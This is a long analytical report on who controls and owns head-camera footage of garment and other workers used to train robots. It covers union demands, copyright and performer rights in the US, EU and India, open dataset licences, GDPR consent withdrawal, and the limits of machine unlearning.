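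Under the agreement, the union sets minimum terms that no performer can bargain away, and each performer then decides whether to accept a particular use. The agreement's main AI protections cover replicas of individual performers. They are much less useful against the kind of model robot developers train, a general one that learns from thousands of people and copies none of them recognisably.

Performers also have more bargaining power than tailors. A studio can't easily replace a trained performer partway through a game, while a collector who loses access to one sewing floor can try another.

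### What unions have demanded since

As of early December 2026, no union seems to have signed an agreement specifically about footage for training robots. California's labour federation made the most direct demand when it sponsored AB 2027, a state bill that failed. Other unions have concentrated on surveillance or on the robots themselves.

The largest dispute over robots took place at Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, the maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026 the South Korean union declared that it would not accept any Atlas robots without an agreement (김, *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동*, 2026). In June, 92% of its 39,668 members backed a strike, partly over automation (Stan, *Hyundai robot strike*, 2026). Strikes then reduced production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles. Under the tentative deal of August, Hyundai promised to share information on new projects and to respond jointly with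 the union to changes such as robotics (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). It also agreed to hire 500 technical workers over two years (권 and 황, *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 2026). These concessions fall well short of the veto the union had demanded in January.

In the United States, the car workers' union UAW has asked for a share of the gains from robots (Carscoops, *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*, 2026). American unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against job losses (Economic Policy Institute, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*). Journalists have the most contracts that mention AI explicitly, with 85 to 90 at the NewsGuild (Tsipursky, *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules*, 2026). The Canadian public employees' union CUPE advises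 its branches to demand advance notice of any new data collection and an annual list of the personal data the employer holds. That list would be especially useful to garment workers, since even the managers at Pearl Apparel didn't know what the cameras were for.

Responding to the head cameras in India, Amarjeet Kaur, general secretary of the All India Trade Union Congress, told Arab News that unions want to protect people's livelihoods and dignity, not to stop new technology (*Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements*, 2026). She conceded that nobody would be able to stop AI while corporations control it.

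### Workers whom collective rights miss

About 45% of German workers have a works council, so more than half lack the strongest of these tools. In the United States, about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that even where works councils exist, they can't contain the risks of AI alone and will need standards that apply beyond a single company. This conclusion is unsurprising because Klengel directs a labour law institute linked to the German unions, but the small share of workplaces with a council supports it.

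The gap is wider where collectors film most. Kaur's federation counts only 80 million people with work protections in an Indian workforce of 670 million. Fewer than 20% of the country's factory employees have a written contract, according to The India Forum. Under the Industrial Relations Code, a union normally needs the support of 51% of the workers on the employer's roll to bargain alone, and workers supplied by a contractor may not be on that roll. The vendors in the Bengaluru market have no common employer to bargain with. Self-employed people who agree on a minimum price may break competition law, although the European Commission's 2022 guidelines protect many who work through platforms.

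Collective decisions can also override individuals, since a majority that wants the money could vote to put cameras on everyone. A 2023 New Zealand public-sector agreement, which Public Services International's *Digital Bargaining Hub* includes among its model clauses, avoids this problem for biometric data. The union negotiated limits on how the data are used, and each employee can still refuse to provide them without harm to their job. A footage agreement could copy that rule word for word.

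A tailor who wants to sell when the majority refuses is harder to answer. In the example above, her sale earns her 7,980 rupees and costs her 999 colleagues 19,980 between them, which gives them a fair claim to a say. But that claim depends on the invented loss of 20 rupees per worker. If the true figure is 1 rupee, the majority would be denying her about 8,000 rupees to save itself about 1,000. A union that wants to ban the recordings should have evidence of the harm and consider a paid agreement first.

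The strongest objection is that collectors can go elsewhere. RoboCap-10k drew on 11 countries, so a refusal in one would have left ten. Hyundai could do something similar with robots, since it plans to deploy its first humanoids in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, outside the Korean union's reach. Workers have some leverage because developers want variety, and more footage from Karur can't replace footage from a whole country's workshops. But a developer would pay much extra only if it valued that variety highly.

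Garment workers may gain more by negotiating through the brands that buy the clothes they make. Pearl Global has factories in India, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Indonesia and Guatemala and supplies Zara, Gap and Primark. Zara's owner, Inditex, has a global agreement with IndustriALL, an international federation of industrial unions, on labour standards in its suppliers' factories. If Inditex and IndustriALL added a clause on cameras worn by workers, it would apply in several countries, and a collector could not avoid it by moving to another Inditex supplier.

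## Who owns a recording of skilled work

A clause on cameras in a brand's global agreement could decide whether a collector may film in a supplier's factory, but not who owns the footage. Suppose a collector puts a camera on a master tailor near Delhi whose factory supplies a fashion brand. She assembles a jacket in 20 minutes, and the collector sells the clip to a robot developer along with thousands of others. According to eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026), it isn't obvious who benefits from captured expertise beyond the employer. Who should benefit is still an open moral question. The legal position is clearer, because "the data" consists of seven things that someone might own, and most of them have a fairly predictable holder. The table shows the probable holder of each if the factory were in the United States, the EU or India.

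| | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the video | Uncertain: collector, factory or nobody | Probably nobody, but whoever organised the filming has a separate producer's right | Collector |
| Likeness | Tailor, if recognisable | Tailor, if recognisable | Tailor, if recognisable |
| Performer's right | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly the tailor |
| The skill itself | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
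| Confidential designs and processes | Brand and factory | Brand and factory | Brand and factory |
| Compiled dataset | Collector, with thin protection | Collector, with an extra right if it is an EU company | Collector, with thin protection |
| Trained model | Developer, mainly through secrecy | Developer, mainly through secrecy | Developer, perhaps with copyright too |

The tailor keeps her privacy rights in the footage as long as it identifies her, no matter who owns it. But as Pasi notes, those rights don't settle whether she has any continuing claim once a company sells the footage.

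### Copyright in video from a worn camera

In the United States, copyright requires a human author and a little creativity. The Copyright Office won't register what a machine produces automatically without a person's creative input. In *Does the Name “Naruto” Ring a Bell?*, LoMonte and Reed (2025) conclude that raw doorbell-camera video probably has no author, because the homeowner aims the camera for safety rather than artistic reasons and doesn't choose when it records. They think a skier wearing a GoPro probably owns his film, although he has little control over where his head points.

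The skier at least set out to film his run, but the tailor wears the camera because someone told her to, and she looks wherever the needle is. Her case therefore falls somewhere between the skier's and the homeowner's.

Courts don't ask for much creativity, however. *Whyte Monkee Productions, LLC v. Netflix, Inc.* (2026) concerned clips by Timothy Sepi, a former videographer at an Oklahoma zoo, that Netflix used in its series *Tiger King*. Sepi had filmed a funeral mostly by leaving a camera running on a tripod, and the trial judge thought a jury could find that video original. Szynol (2025) objects that the video is no more creative than security footage. Netflix won anyway, because its 66-second excerpt was fair use.

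If the tailor's clip is creative enough, the collector can cite some precedents for claiming to be its author. In *Lindsay v. The Wrecked and Abandoned Vessel R.M.S. Titanic* (1999), a film-maker claimed footage of the wreck although he had never dived to it. He said he had drawn storyboards, directed the lighting and camera angles, and checked the results every day. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage, holding that someone with that much control could be the author. According to Justia's summary of *16 Casa Duse, LLC v. Merkin* (2015), an appeals court gave the raw footage of a film to the production company rather than the director. A collector that scripts tasks in a studio kitchen resembles the film-maker, but on the sewing floor it chooses little more than the position of the camera on the tailor's head. IP Tech Knowledgy's *Ownership of Videos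 Taken with Remote Cameras*, a law firm's note, argues that placing a remote camera should be enough to make someone the author.

If the tailor herself were the author, her employer might still own the copyright, because American law treats an employer as the author of a "work made for hire". Under the model jury instructions in the Ninth Circuit's *17.11 Copyright Interests*, an employee's work belongs to the employer if it meets three conditions:

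- It is the kind of work the employee was hired to create.
- She made it substantially within the authorised time and place.
- She made it at least partly to serve the employer.

The clip meets the second condition and probably the third. The first is doubtful, because the factory hired her to make jackets. The factory could reply that employers often add tasks, and that wearing the camera was part of her job that day.

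Seven of the videos in *Whyte Monkee* dated from Sepi's time at the zoo, and he argued on appeal that his job there covered only filming tours. The judges held that he had raised this too late, so the case doesn't settle the point. According to the National Law Review, the trial judge had relied on evidence that filming was one of Sepi's duties. A tailor's employer would have little such evidence, but this helps the tailor less than it seems to, because the best reason to think that filming wasn't her job is that she was only sewing, which is also the best reason to think that she isn't an author.

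Freelancers have a stronger claim to their recordings than employees do. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, a commissioned contribution to an audiovisual work belongs to the customer from the start only if both sides sign a written agreement calling it a work made for hire. An American who films her own chores for an app without signing anything may well own the clips.

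In the EU, copyright in a film requires free and creative choices by its author, and the principal director counts as an author. A clip that nobody directed probably has no copyright. But *Directive 2006/115/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) also gives rights to the producer of a film's first recording, and defines "film" to include plain moving images. A 2001 directive adds control over copying, and the protection lasts 50 years. Whoever organised and paid for the filming can therefore own rights in footage that has no author.

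India reaches a similar result more directly. Under *The Copyright Act, 1957*, as India Code publishes it, the author of a film is its producer, the person who "takes the initiative and responsibility for making the work". Any visual recording counts as a film. The usual justification is that a film combines many people's work, so distributors can deal more easily with a single owner, and that the producer took the financial risk. Before the 2012 amendments, Parliament considered making the principal director a joint author but dropped the idea.

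In the tailor's case, the collector took the initiative, so it is probably the producer. If the factory had bought the cameras and planned the recording itself, the factory would be the producer. The tailor has no claim to ownership in either case. The vendors in the Bengaluru market also have no claim, because the Act makes the person who commissions a film for payment its owner, unless the parties agree otherwise. Instawork's ownership therefore doesn't depend on the signatures it failed to get.

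Selling the clip in San Francisco probably wouldn't change this. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the law of the country most closely connected with a work determines who owns it. For this clip, that country is India.

### Her likeness and her performance

The tailor owns her likeness in all three places, but she can enforce her rights in it only if people can recognise her. American states let people object to the commercial use of their identity. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a racing driver whose face was hidden in a cigarette advertisement could sue because the markings on his car identified him. European countries protect a person's image through national laws. Indian judges have developed a similar right, mostly for celebrities. A distinctive ring might make the tailor recognisable to her colleagues, but the developer isn't using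 her identity to sell anything, and the robot doesn't look like her.

A performer's right looks like a better fit, because it protects what a person does rather than what she looks like. The Rome Convention of 1961 lets performers prevent others from recording them without consent and from copying recordings for purposes they didn't agree to. The Pearl workers complained about almost exactly this kind of copying. The right also began in circumstances close to theirs, when the International Labour Organization took up the subject in the 1930s because musicians were losing work to records and radio.

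But Article 3, in the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, defines performers as actors, singers, musicians, dancers and others who "perform literary or artistic works". The tailor doesn't perform a work in the way a violinist performs a sonata, which exists separately from her playing. The tailor could argue that the jacket's design is an artistic work, but sewing the jacket copies the design rather than performing it. Article 9 lets countries protect variety and circus artists who don't perform works, and a state could presumably protect tailors in its own law. Even then, the convention would give her little once she agreed to be filmed, because under Article 19 a performer who agrees to appear in a film loses these protections for it.

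EU law gives performers control over recordings, and member states generally follow the convention's definition of a performer. In the United States, federal law bans unauthorised recordings only of live music, and even actors have little claim to their recorded performances. In *Garcia v. Google*, a federal appeals court refused to treat an actor's five seconds in a film as a separate copyrighted work, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

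India is the exception, because a performance there needn't be of a literary or artistic work. India Code defines it as any live "visual or acoustic presentation", and its list of performers includes acrobats, jugglers, snake charmers and "any other person who makes a performance". The word "presentation" suggests an audience, but a Delhi court held in *Neha Bhasin v. Anand Raj Anand* (2006) that a studio recording counts, so the tailor wouldn't need one. The collector would also cite a 2012 exclusion for people whose part in a film is casual or incidental and who normally get no credit, but that description doesn't easily fit the only person at work in a clip.

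If a worker qualified as a performer, she would have the exclusive right to authorise recordings of her performance. A performer who agrees in writing to appear in a film can't then object to the producer's use of it, but keeps a right to royalties when the performance is used commercially. The Pearl workers say they never agreed to anything. If that is true and they counted as performers, recording them was unlawful. No court seems to have considered whether factory workers are performers, and most judges would probably decide they aren't. The argument has a better chance for Instawork's studio staff, who perform scripted tasks for the camera.

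### Her skill and the factory's secrets

Nobody owns the technique that makes the tailor's clip valuable. American copyright law excludes procedures, processes and methods, and the international TRIPS agreement has the same rule. In *Bikram's Yoga College v. Evolation Yoga* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to protect a sequence of 26 yoga poses because it was a method for improving health. A patent can cover a method only if it is new, and tailors have been setting sleeves for centuries. The developer may therefore train a robot on the tailor's technique, just as a rival tailor may learn it by watching her.

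Employers can own trade secrets, so courts have had to separate those secrets from the skill in an employee's head. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), a chemist left one polish manufacturer for another and kept using formulas he had worked out for the first. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed this because the old employer hadn't taught him any secret and the formulas were part of his own technical knowledge. In *Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler* (1986), about a sales manager who set up a rival van service selling chickens, the English Court of Appeal said judges should consider the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer stressed that the information was secret, and whether it can easily be separated from what the employee is free to use. Indian courts often draw on English cases on this question. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets likewise protects employees' use of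 skills they honestly acquired at work.

The way the tailor eases a sleeve into an armhole is clearly skill, because she can't leave it behind when she changes jobs. The brand's unreleased pattern and the factory's machine settings are different, because someone could write them down and keep them secret. The camera records all three in the same frames, so a factory that lets a collector film may break its promise of confidentiality to the brand. If the collector publishes the clip, the pattern and settings are no longer secret.

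Design law gives a clothing brand only weak protection. Under India's Copyright Act, protection for an unregistered design ends once a manufacturer has made more than fifty copies, which a garment factory can do in a morning. The brand could register the design, but only if nobody has already published it, and a public dataset might count as publication. The brand therefore has a commercial reason to restrict filming, apart from any concern for the tailors.

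The rule on general skill gives the tailor much less. It lets her take her skill to another employer, but it doesn't let her stop others from recording it. This hardly mattered when the only way to get her skill was to hire her or spend years learning from her, but with a camera a factory can keep a usable copy after she leaves.

### The dataset and the model

The collector owns whatever rights exist in the compilation. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory because listing names alphabetically took no creativity, however much work went into it. Choosing which clips to include may be creative enough, but the right would cover only the selection. India's Supreme Court similarly required skill and judgement, not just effort, in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2007).

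The EU also protects the effort of building a database. Its 1996 database directive gives the maker a 15-year right to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting them. In a 2004 case about British horse-racing fixtures, the Court of Justice held that money spent on creating the data doesn't count. A collector would say that the tailor's movements already existed and it only gathered them, while a rival would say that filming created the data. The collector is safer relying on what it spent on checking and cutting clips. Only EU residents and companies can hold the right, so an American collector like Build AI couldn't claim it directly.

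Developers usually protect a trained model through secrecy and contracts. Copyright may not cover the model's parameters in the United States, because a training algorithm sets them and American law requires a human author. Indian copyright may cover them, because India's Act treats the person who "causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated literary work, and literary works include computer programs and tables. None of these laws gives the tailor a share in the model. A regulator can still make a company delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos.

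### Does the tailor own what her labour creates?

Current law gives the tailor very little, but it might be wrong. SFLC.in asks who owns the value of data that workers' labour generates, and many people would answer that the workers do. The classic argument for this comes from John Locke (1689), in *Two Treatises of Government*. Applied to the clip, it runs:

1. Each person owns herself, and therefore her labour.
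2. Someone who mixes her labour with a thing that nobody owns makes it hers, at least if she leaves enough, and as good, for others.
3. The tailor mixed her labour with the recording.
4. So the recording is hers.

The first premise is plausible, but she can still sell her labour. Locke counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as the master's property, so he can't have thought that wage workers own what they make.

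Robert Nozick challenged the second premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that if he poured his tomato juice into the sea, he would lose the juice rather than come to own the sea. The tailor's claim is even harder to defend because the camera and the cloth, unlike the sea, already had owners.

The third premise is only partly true. She made the jacket, but the collector did the recording and supplied the equipment. Buyers pay for her movements rather than the camerawork, so she still contributed a large share of the recording's value.

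Locke's condition that an owner must leave enough for others also limits the claim. She can own this clip without taking anything from other tailors, who can film themselves, but owning the technique would let her stop them from working, including the people who taught her. So the argument can't support a right in the skill, which she would need to stop a robot from learning it from somebody else. It still supports the idea that nobody may use her labour for a purpose she didn't agree to, but that requires her consent rather than ownership.

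The "data as labour" proposal avoids some of these problems. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) write that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activities that firms may collect for free. They propose treating data as the product of work and paying people for it. They argue that payment would improve the quality of the data and create a new kind of job, and that unions of data workers could bargain with the platforms.

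"Data as labour" rests on the premise that data come from work, which is far truer of a tailor than of someone scrolling through social media. Its premise about incentives is weaker for her, because she would sew the jacket just as well without the payment. The payment would mainly reward her for wearing the camera properly, which matters to collectors because they discard much of what they record. But the proposal doesn't establish that she owns the clip. Workers normally earn a wage for their labour without owning what they make, as in a car factory. Taken literally, "data as labour" is an argument about fair payment and bargaining power.

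### Has the employer already bought the work?

A factory owner might reply that he has already paid her for the 20 minutes. His argument also has three steps:

1. Her wage buys her work during the shift and whatever it produces.
2. The recording is something that her work produced during the shift.
3. Owners may sell what they have bought.

The first premise is too broad, because her contract covers only an agreed kind of work. SFLC.in points out that Pronto's cleaners signed up to clean, not to contribute to AI development, and the same applies to a tailor. Employers may change duties within reason, and a factory could put recording in its contracts. But the Pearl workers agreed to their wages before they knew of any market for the footage, so those wages can't have included payment for it.

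The second premise is also wrong. An employer pays to use a worker's skill for a number of hours, but the worker keeps the skill, as the chemist's employer discovered. A recording is valuable because others can use it to reproduce that skill after the shift ends. An employer who sells the recording is therefore selling something the contract left with the worker.

The owner can reasonably reply that employers have always had workers' skills taught or written down. If he asked a master tailor to train an apprentice, or had an engineer write down her method, few people would say that he had taken something he hadn't bought. Recording her to train robots differs mostly in scale. An apprentice takes years to train, can work at only one machine and needs wages, whereas a developer can copy a trained model onto every robot it sells. Teaching is also often part of a master tailor's job, and she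 knows that she is doing it. The owner's argument is therefore fairly good where the contract mentions recording and the worker could refuse it, and poor where a supervisor handed out cameras and said they were for quality control.

The third premise fails in the ordinary case too. The factory can't freely sell the jackets, because the brand's contract restricts what it does with them.

### The case against any property right in data

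Lothar Determann (2018) argues in *No One Owns Data* that the law is right to leave data unowned, because new property rights would hinder innovation and free speech without improving privacy. Property rights in land keep people from overusing it, but a clip doesn't wear out when people copy it. Copyright encourages people to create, but tailors already sew jackets without that incentive. The European Commission suggested a right for producers of machine-generated data in 2017 but later dropped the idea.

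Too many owners can also make a thing unusable. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) describes shops in Moscow that stood empty because so many people held rights over each one, while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Similarly, the tailor, the colleagues in view, the factory, the brand and the collector could each block the use of one 20-minute clip. This is a smaller problem for robot training than it seems, because a developer can drop one tailor's clip with little effect.

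A more serious problem is that a property right might leave the tailor with less control than she has now. If she owned the clip outright, a collector could buy it from her permanently for whatever price she accepted that day, whereas under the GDPR she can withdraw her consent later.

These arguments count equally against the rights that companies already have. In 2005 the European Commission evaluated its own database right and found no proof that it had led companies to produce more databases. Yet a European collector has that right, and a producer's right in the footage, while the tailor has neither. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance without making the tailor an owner. Under the 2006 directive, a European performer who signs away the rental right in a film keeps a claim to fair payment that she can't waive. A similar claim for recorded workers would survive any contract a supervisor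 gave them to sign.

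## What a dataset licence can and cannot grant

The owner of a recording usually lets other people use it through a licence. The RoboCap-10k licence lets anyone who downloads the dataset copy the clips, edit them and sell products based on them. But it depends on earlier permissions, starting with the factory worker's, and can't replace any that are missing.

### The chain of permissions

Hughes and colleagues describe a chain of permissions for the RoboCap-10k collection, from the wearer's consent form through her employer's data agreement to the collectors' Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0. A robot developer relies on that licence when it trains a model on the collection.

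Each party can grant only the rights it holds. The wearer can agree to the use of her own image and movements. Her employer can only allow filming in the factory and disclose its own secrets. The collector can license the compiled dataset and any copyright it owns.

A licensor can't grant rights it doesn't have, a rule lawyers call *nemo dat quod non habet*. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle at a fair price usually still has to give it back, and copyright law works in much the same way. If the collector doesn't hold the rights to a clip, its licence grants no rights, and a developer who copies the clip in good faith can still infringe copyright.

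A copyright owner can let a collector pass permission on to its customers, but under the GDPR a wearer's consent covers only the controllers named in the consent request.

Legal protection also weakens as a dataset passes from one party to the next. RoboCap-10k's local partners are responsible for obeying the law, but CC BY 4.0 gives downloaders no warranty. If a partner broke the law, a developer who relied on the dataset would probably have no claim against the partner or the collectors.

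### What fails when a permission is missing

The workers at Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel say they never consented. Build AI's two public datasets can't include their footage, because both came out in 2025, before the cameras arrived. If Build AI published the footage now, the copyright licence would probably be valid, because Indian law gives a film's copyright to whoever organised the filming, whether or not the people in it agreed.

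The other permissions would fail. A European developer with identifiable footage would struggle to show that its interests outweigh those of tailors who were misled about why they were being filmed. In their December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a regulator can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. They also expect a company that uses someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

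Even when a worker has consented to being filmed, a dataset licence can fail because the licensor doesn't own the copyright. If a freelancer in the United States still owns the clips of her own chores because she signed nothing, the app that collected them had no copyright to license. Its customers would have to rely on fair use, even if they acted in good faith.

The worker's permission can also be narrower than the licence. According to Amirian and colleagues, Hub Labs' contributors agreed that their recordings could be used to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. The company then released the footage for any purpose under CC BY 4.0, with no limits beyond those in the licence. An advertising agency could therefore use a contributor's clip in a commercial without infringing Hub Labs' copyright, even though the contributor never agreed to that use.

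### The terms of published datasets

Publishers of egocentric data have chosen very different licence terms. *EgoTools* (Tian, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the last dataset in the table, contains 100 hours of tool use recorded mainly with students.

| Dataset | Licence | Commercial use | Can the publisher revoke it? | Terms about the people recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | None |
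| HubEgo-100K and RoboCap-10k | CC BY 4.0 | Yes, with credit | Not while the user keeps to the terms | Privacy and publicity rights excluded |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Not while the user keeps to the terms | Privacy and publicity rights excluded |
| Ego4D | Signed agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| EgoTools | Research-use licence | Research only | Not stated | Not intended for identification, biometric profiling or surveillance |

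EPIC-KITCHENS-100 shows 37 people in their own kitchens. Its licence doesn't let most robot companies use the footage, because it forbids commercial use. Only the copyright owner can enforce that condition, so a participant who recognised her kitchen in a company's training set couldn't sue under the licence.

The ban on commercial use also depends on copyright. According to Creative Commons' *4.0/License subject matter*, a page from the drafting of version 4.0, the organisation designed its licences not to impose conditions where the law requires no permission. Raw head-camera video may have no copyright in the United States, in which case a developer there could ignore the ban.

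A signed agreement like Ego4D's is a contract, so it can bind the people who sign it even if nobody owns the footage. The publisher can require signers to delete a clip on request, and it knows whom to ask. But the contract doesn't bind a stranger who gets a leaked copy.

Some footage circulates before its licence is settled. In a dataset card, EgoSuite (2026) tells users not to identify participants but leaves the licence for the dataset's owner to confirm before the public launch.

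### What CC BY 4.0 covers

The summary page of Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* licence warns that publicity, privacy or moral rights may limit how people use the material, and the full licence explains why. Publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their identity.

The definitions limit the licence to copyright and similar rights, including the EU's database right, that "the Licensor has authority to license". This follows the *nemo dat* rule that no one can grant rights they don't have.

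Section 2(a) makes the grant worldwide, free and irrevocable. It also forbids anyone who shares the material from adding terms that restrict the next recipient. A university that reposted RoboCap-10k couldn't make its users promise to delete a worker's clips on request.

Under Section 2(b), CC BY 4.0 does not license moral, publicity, privacy or similar personality rights. The licensor waives its own rights of this kind as far as necessary for people to use the material. A tailor who posted a video of her own hands under the licence would therefore waive some of her own privacy rights. If Hub Labs posts the video, it waives only the company's rights, which include few privacy rights, and not the tailor's.

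Section 5 excludes warranties, including any promise that the licensor owns the material or that using it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. A publisher can add requests, such as asking users not to identify anyone, but the licence doesn't make those requests binding.

The licence doesn't mention data protection law. Creative Commons' *BY NC SA comparison chart* (2012), from the drafting of version 4.0, included a sentence saying that such laws were outside the licence and that users were responsible for obeying them. The final text dropped the sentence, but users are still responsible, because a copyright licence can't exempt anyone from the GDPR.

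This problem has already arisen with photographs. In 2007 Virgin Mobile Australia used a Flickr photo of Alison Chang, a Texas teenager, in an advertisement. The photographer had posted it under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use, but nobody had asked Chang for permission. Her family sued in Texas, and in 2009 a judge dismissed the case because the company had too little connection with the state, so the court never decided whether her permission was needed.

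The facial measurements in *Vance v. Microsoft*, the Illinois biometric case, also came from Flickr photos under Creative Commons licences. Microsoft won because the relevant conduct hadn't happened mainly in Illinois, not because of the licences.

### What Apache 2.0 covers

Build AI released its footage of factory workers under Apache 2.0, which Sinclair's *Licence Profile* describes as a widely used open source software licence. The licence, as reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, defines the work in terms of "source" and "object" form, roughly the code that programmers edit and the code that computers run. A video of a man soldering fits these definitions poorly, but a court would probably still read the licence as covering the video's copyright.

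Sections 2 and 3 of the licence grant perpetual, irrevocable copyright and patent licences. Section 6 withholds the licensor's trade names and trademarks, but the licence doesn't mention anyone's face, hands or voice. Users get no permission to exploit these, because the grant covers only copyright and patents. Still, a developer who reads only the licence gets no warning that the people in the video may have rights. The dataset cards for Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* and *Egocentric-10K* don't mention consent either.

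Section 7 excludes any warranty of title or non-infringement and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Section 9 lets anyone who redistributes the work sell a warranty on their own behalf. A buyer who wants assurance about the workers' consent could pay for one. It would compensate the buyer if a claim arose, but it would not replace any missing consent.

### An irrevocable licence and revocable consent

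A worker can withdraw her consent under the GDPR at any time, but a collector that has released footage of her under Apache 2.0 or CC BY 4.0 can't revoke that licence. The copyright permission it grants is separate from her permission to use her personal data. After she withdraws, a developer in Berlin may still have a valid copyright licence for footage it can no longer lawfully keep.

It is harder to say whether her consent was ever valid, but the better view is that a person can validly consent to an irrevocable public release. The GDPR's right to erasure, in Article 17, explicitly covers data that a controller has made public and requires only reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request, so its drafters must have expected some copies to survive. A critic could argue that such consent is invalid because the GDPR requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting, and nobody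 can easily undo a publication. The consent form has to explain that copies may survive, and a regulator could fairly ask why the collector chose an open licence when a signed agreement would have let it recall the footage.

Before the GDPR, German courts gave more weight to the company's interests. In 2015 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a former employee of an air-conditioning firm who wanted the firm to remove a promotional film in which he briefly appeared. The court held that his written consent hadn't ended with his job and that he needed a plausible reason to revoke it. Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent without giving a reason.

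### A wearer withdraws after six months

Suppose a Spanish seamstress gave valid consent, the collectors of RoboCap-10k published her footage in December 2026, and she withdraws her consent in June 2027. The GDPR probably applies to the American collectors, because they monitored her behaviour in the EU by filming her shifts.

Collectors normally have a month to respond to a wearer's erasure request. They have to delete their originals, including the versions with unblurred faces, and any copies at the regional data centre, so they must know which clips are hers. A collector that has destroyed its register may reply that it can't identify her. Under the GDPR, her right to erasure then doesn't apply unless she supplies information that identifies her, and she would have to search more than a million episodes for footage of her own hands. Collectors can avoid this by giving each wearer a slip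 with her code on the first day.

Hughes and colleagues offer the dataset in 412 parts of about 25 hours each. To remove the worker's clips from the public copy, the collectors would have to rebuild every part that contains them. They would also have to remove the clips from a second version, which another company hosts. Build AI could remove a worker's clips faster because it keeps each worker's videos in a separate folder. But Hugging Face, which hosts these datasets, keeps earlier versions of files, so the publisher also has to purge the history.

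Copies that others have downloaded are much harder to reach. Users downloaded Egocentric-100K 245,334 times in one month of 2026, according to Build AI's dataset card. One user can download it many times, so the number of people is smaller but probably still in the thousands. Build AI requires users to share their contact details, so it could write to them.

In *Proximus* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar chain. Several companies, relying on the same consent, had published a telephone subscriber's details in directories, and he wanted them removed. The Court held that he needed to withdraw his consent with only one of the companies, and that any company receiving such a request must inform the others. The seamstress can therefore write to the collectors alone, and they must pass her request on.

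Some recipients will have passed the footage on. The *Dataset Card for Egocentric 10K* from Voxel51, a software company, describes a separate copy of 408 clips showing eight workers from one factory. Voxel51 asks users not to use the clips for surveillance or biometric identification, but it offers them under Apache 2.0, which contains no such limits. Build AI can't delete that copy, and neither the collector nor a European regulator has much power over an American laboratory that ignores the request.

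A developer might delete the seamstress's video but keep the hand-pose data derived from it, a kind of data RoboCap-10k includes. If the data still include her code or her finger lengths, they may be her personal data, and the developer should delete them too. If the developer has already converted them into a robot's joint angles and deleted the code, it may have nothing left that relates to her. Captions can also remain after the video is deleted. Khandelwal's *Kriya-Egocentric-100K* contains machine-written descriptions of five of Build AI's videos, one file per video.

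Few publishers explain any of this to the people they record. In *EgoTools*, Tian and colleagues at least describe a procedure. Participants can ask for their data to be excluded before release, and the team handles later requests according to "the applicable consent terms, dataset license, and release procedures". This promises little, because the paper sets out none of the three and doesn't commit the team to deleting anything. Hub Labs' datasheet is worse, because it follows a standard list of questions but omits the one about how people can revoke their consent.

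In India, a worker who withdraws consent after May 2027 can make the collector stop using her data and erase it, and the collector must make its contractors do the same. The DPDP Act doesn't require the collector to notify everyone who has downloaded a public copy.

### Removing one worker from a trained model

By June 2027 some developers will have trained models on the seamstress's footage. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch.

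The surest way to remove a worker's influence from a trained model is still to retrain it without her footage. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation this takes by splitting the data into parts, training a separate small model on each and combining their answers. If one person withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used her data. With 20 parts, one withdrawal takes about 5% of the original training computation.

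The saving disappears as more people withdraw. If each person's footage is in one randomly chosen part, the expected share of parts to retrain after K withdrawals is

1 − (1 − 1/20)^K.

After 14 withdrawals it is 51%. If 1% of Hub Labs' 12,227 contributors withdrew, it would be 99.8%, and the method would save the developer almost nothing over retraining from scratch. The method also suits robot developers poorly because they usually train one large model on all their data.

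Faster methods adjust the finished model until it no longer appears to retain the data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on language models and found that they mostly hid the knowledge instead of removing it. On average, the models showed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at first, and 83% after the researchers stored their parameters at lower precision, a routine way to reduce the memory and computing a model needs.

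*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting someone's examples doesn't delete what a model can learn from similar examples. Thousands of other people sewed the same seam, so unlearning the seamstress's recordings could restore some of her privacy, but the robot would still know how to sew it.

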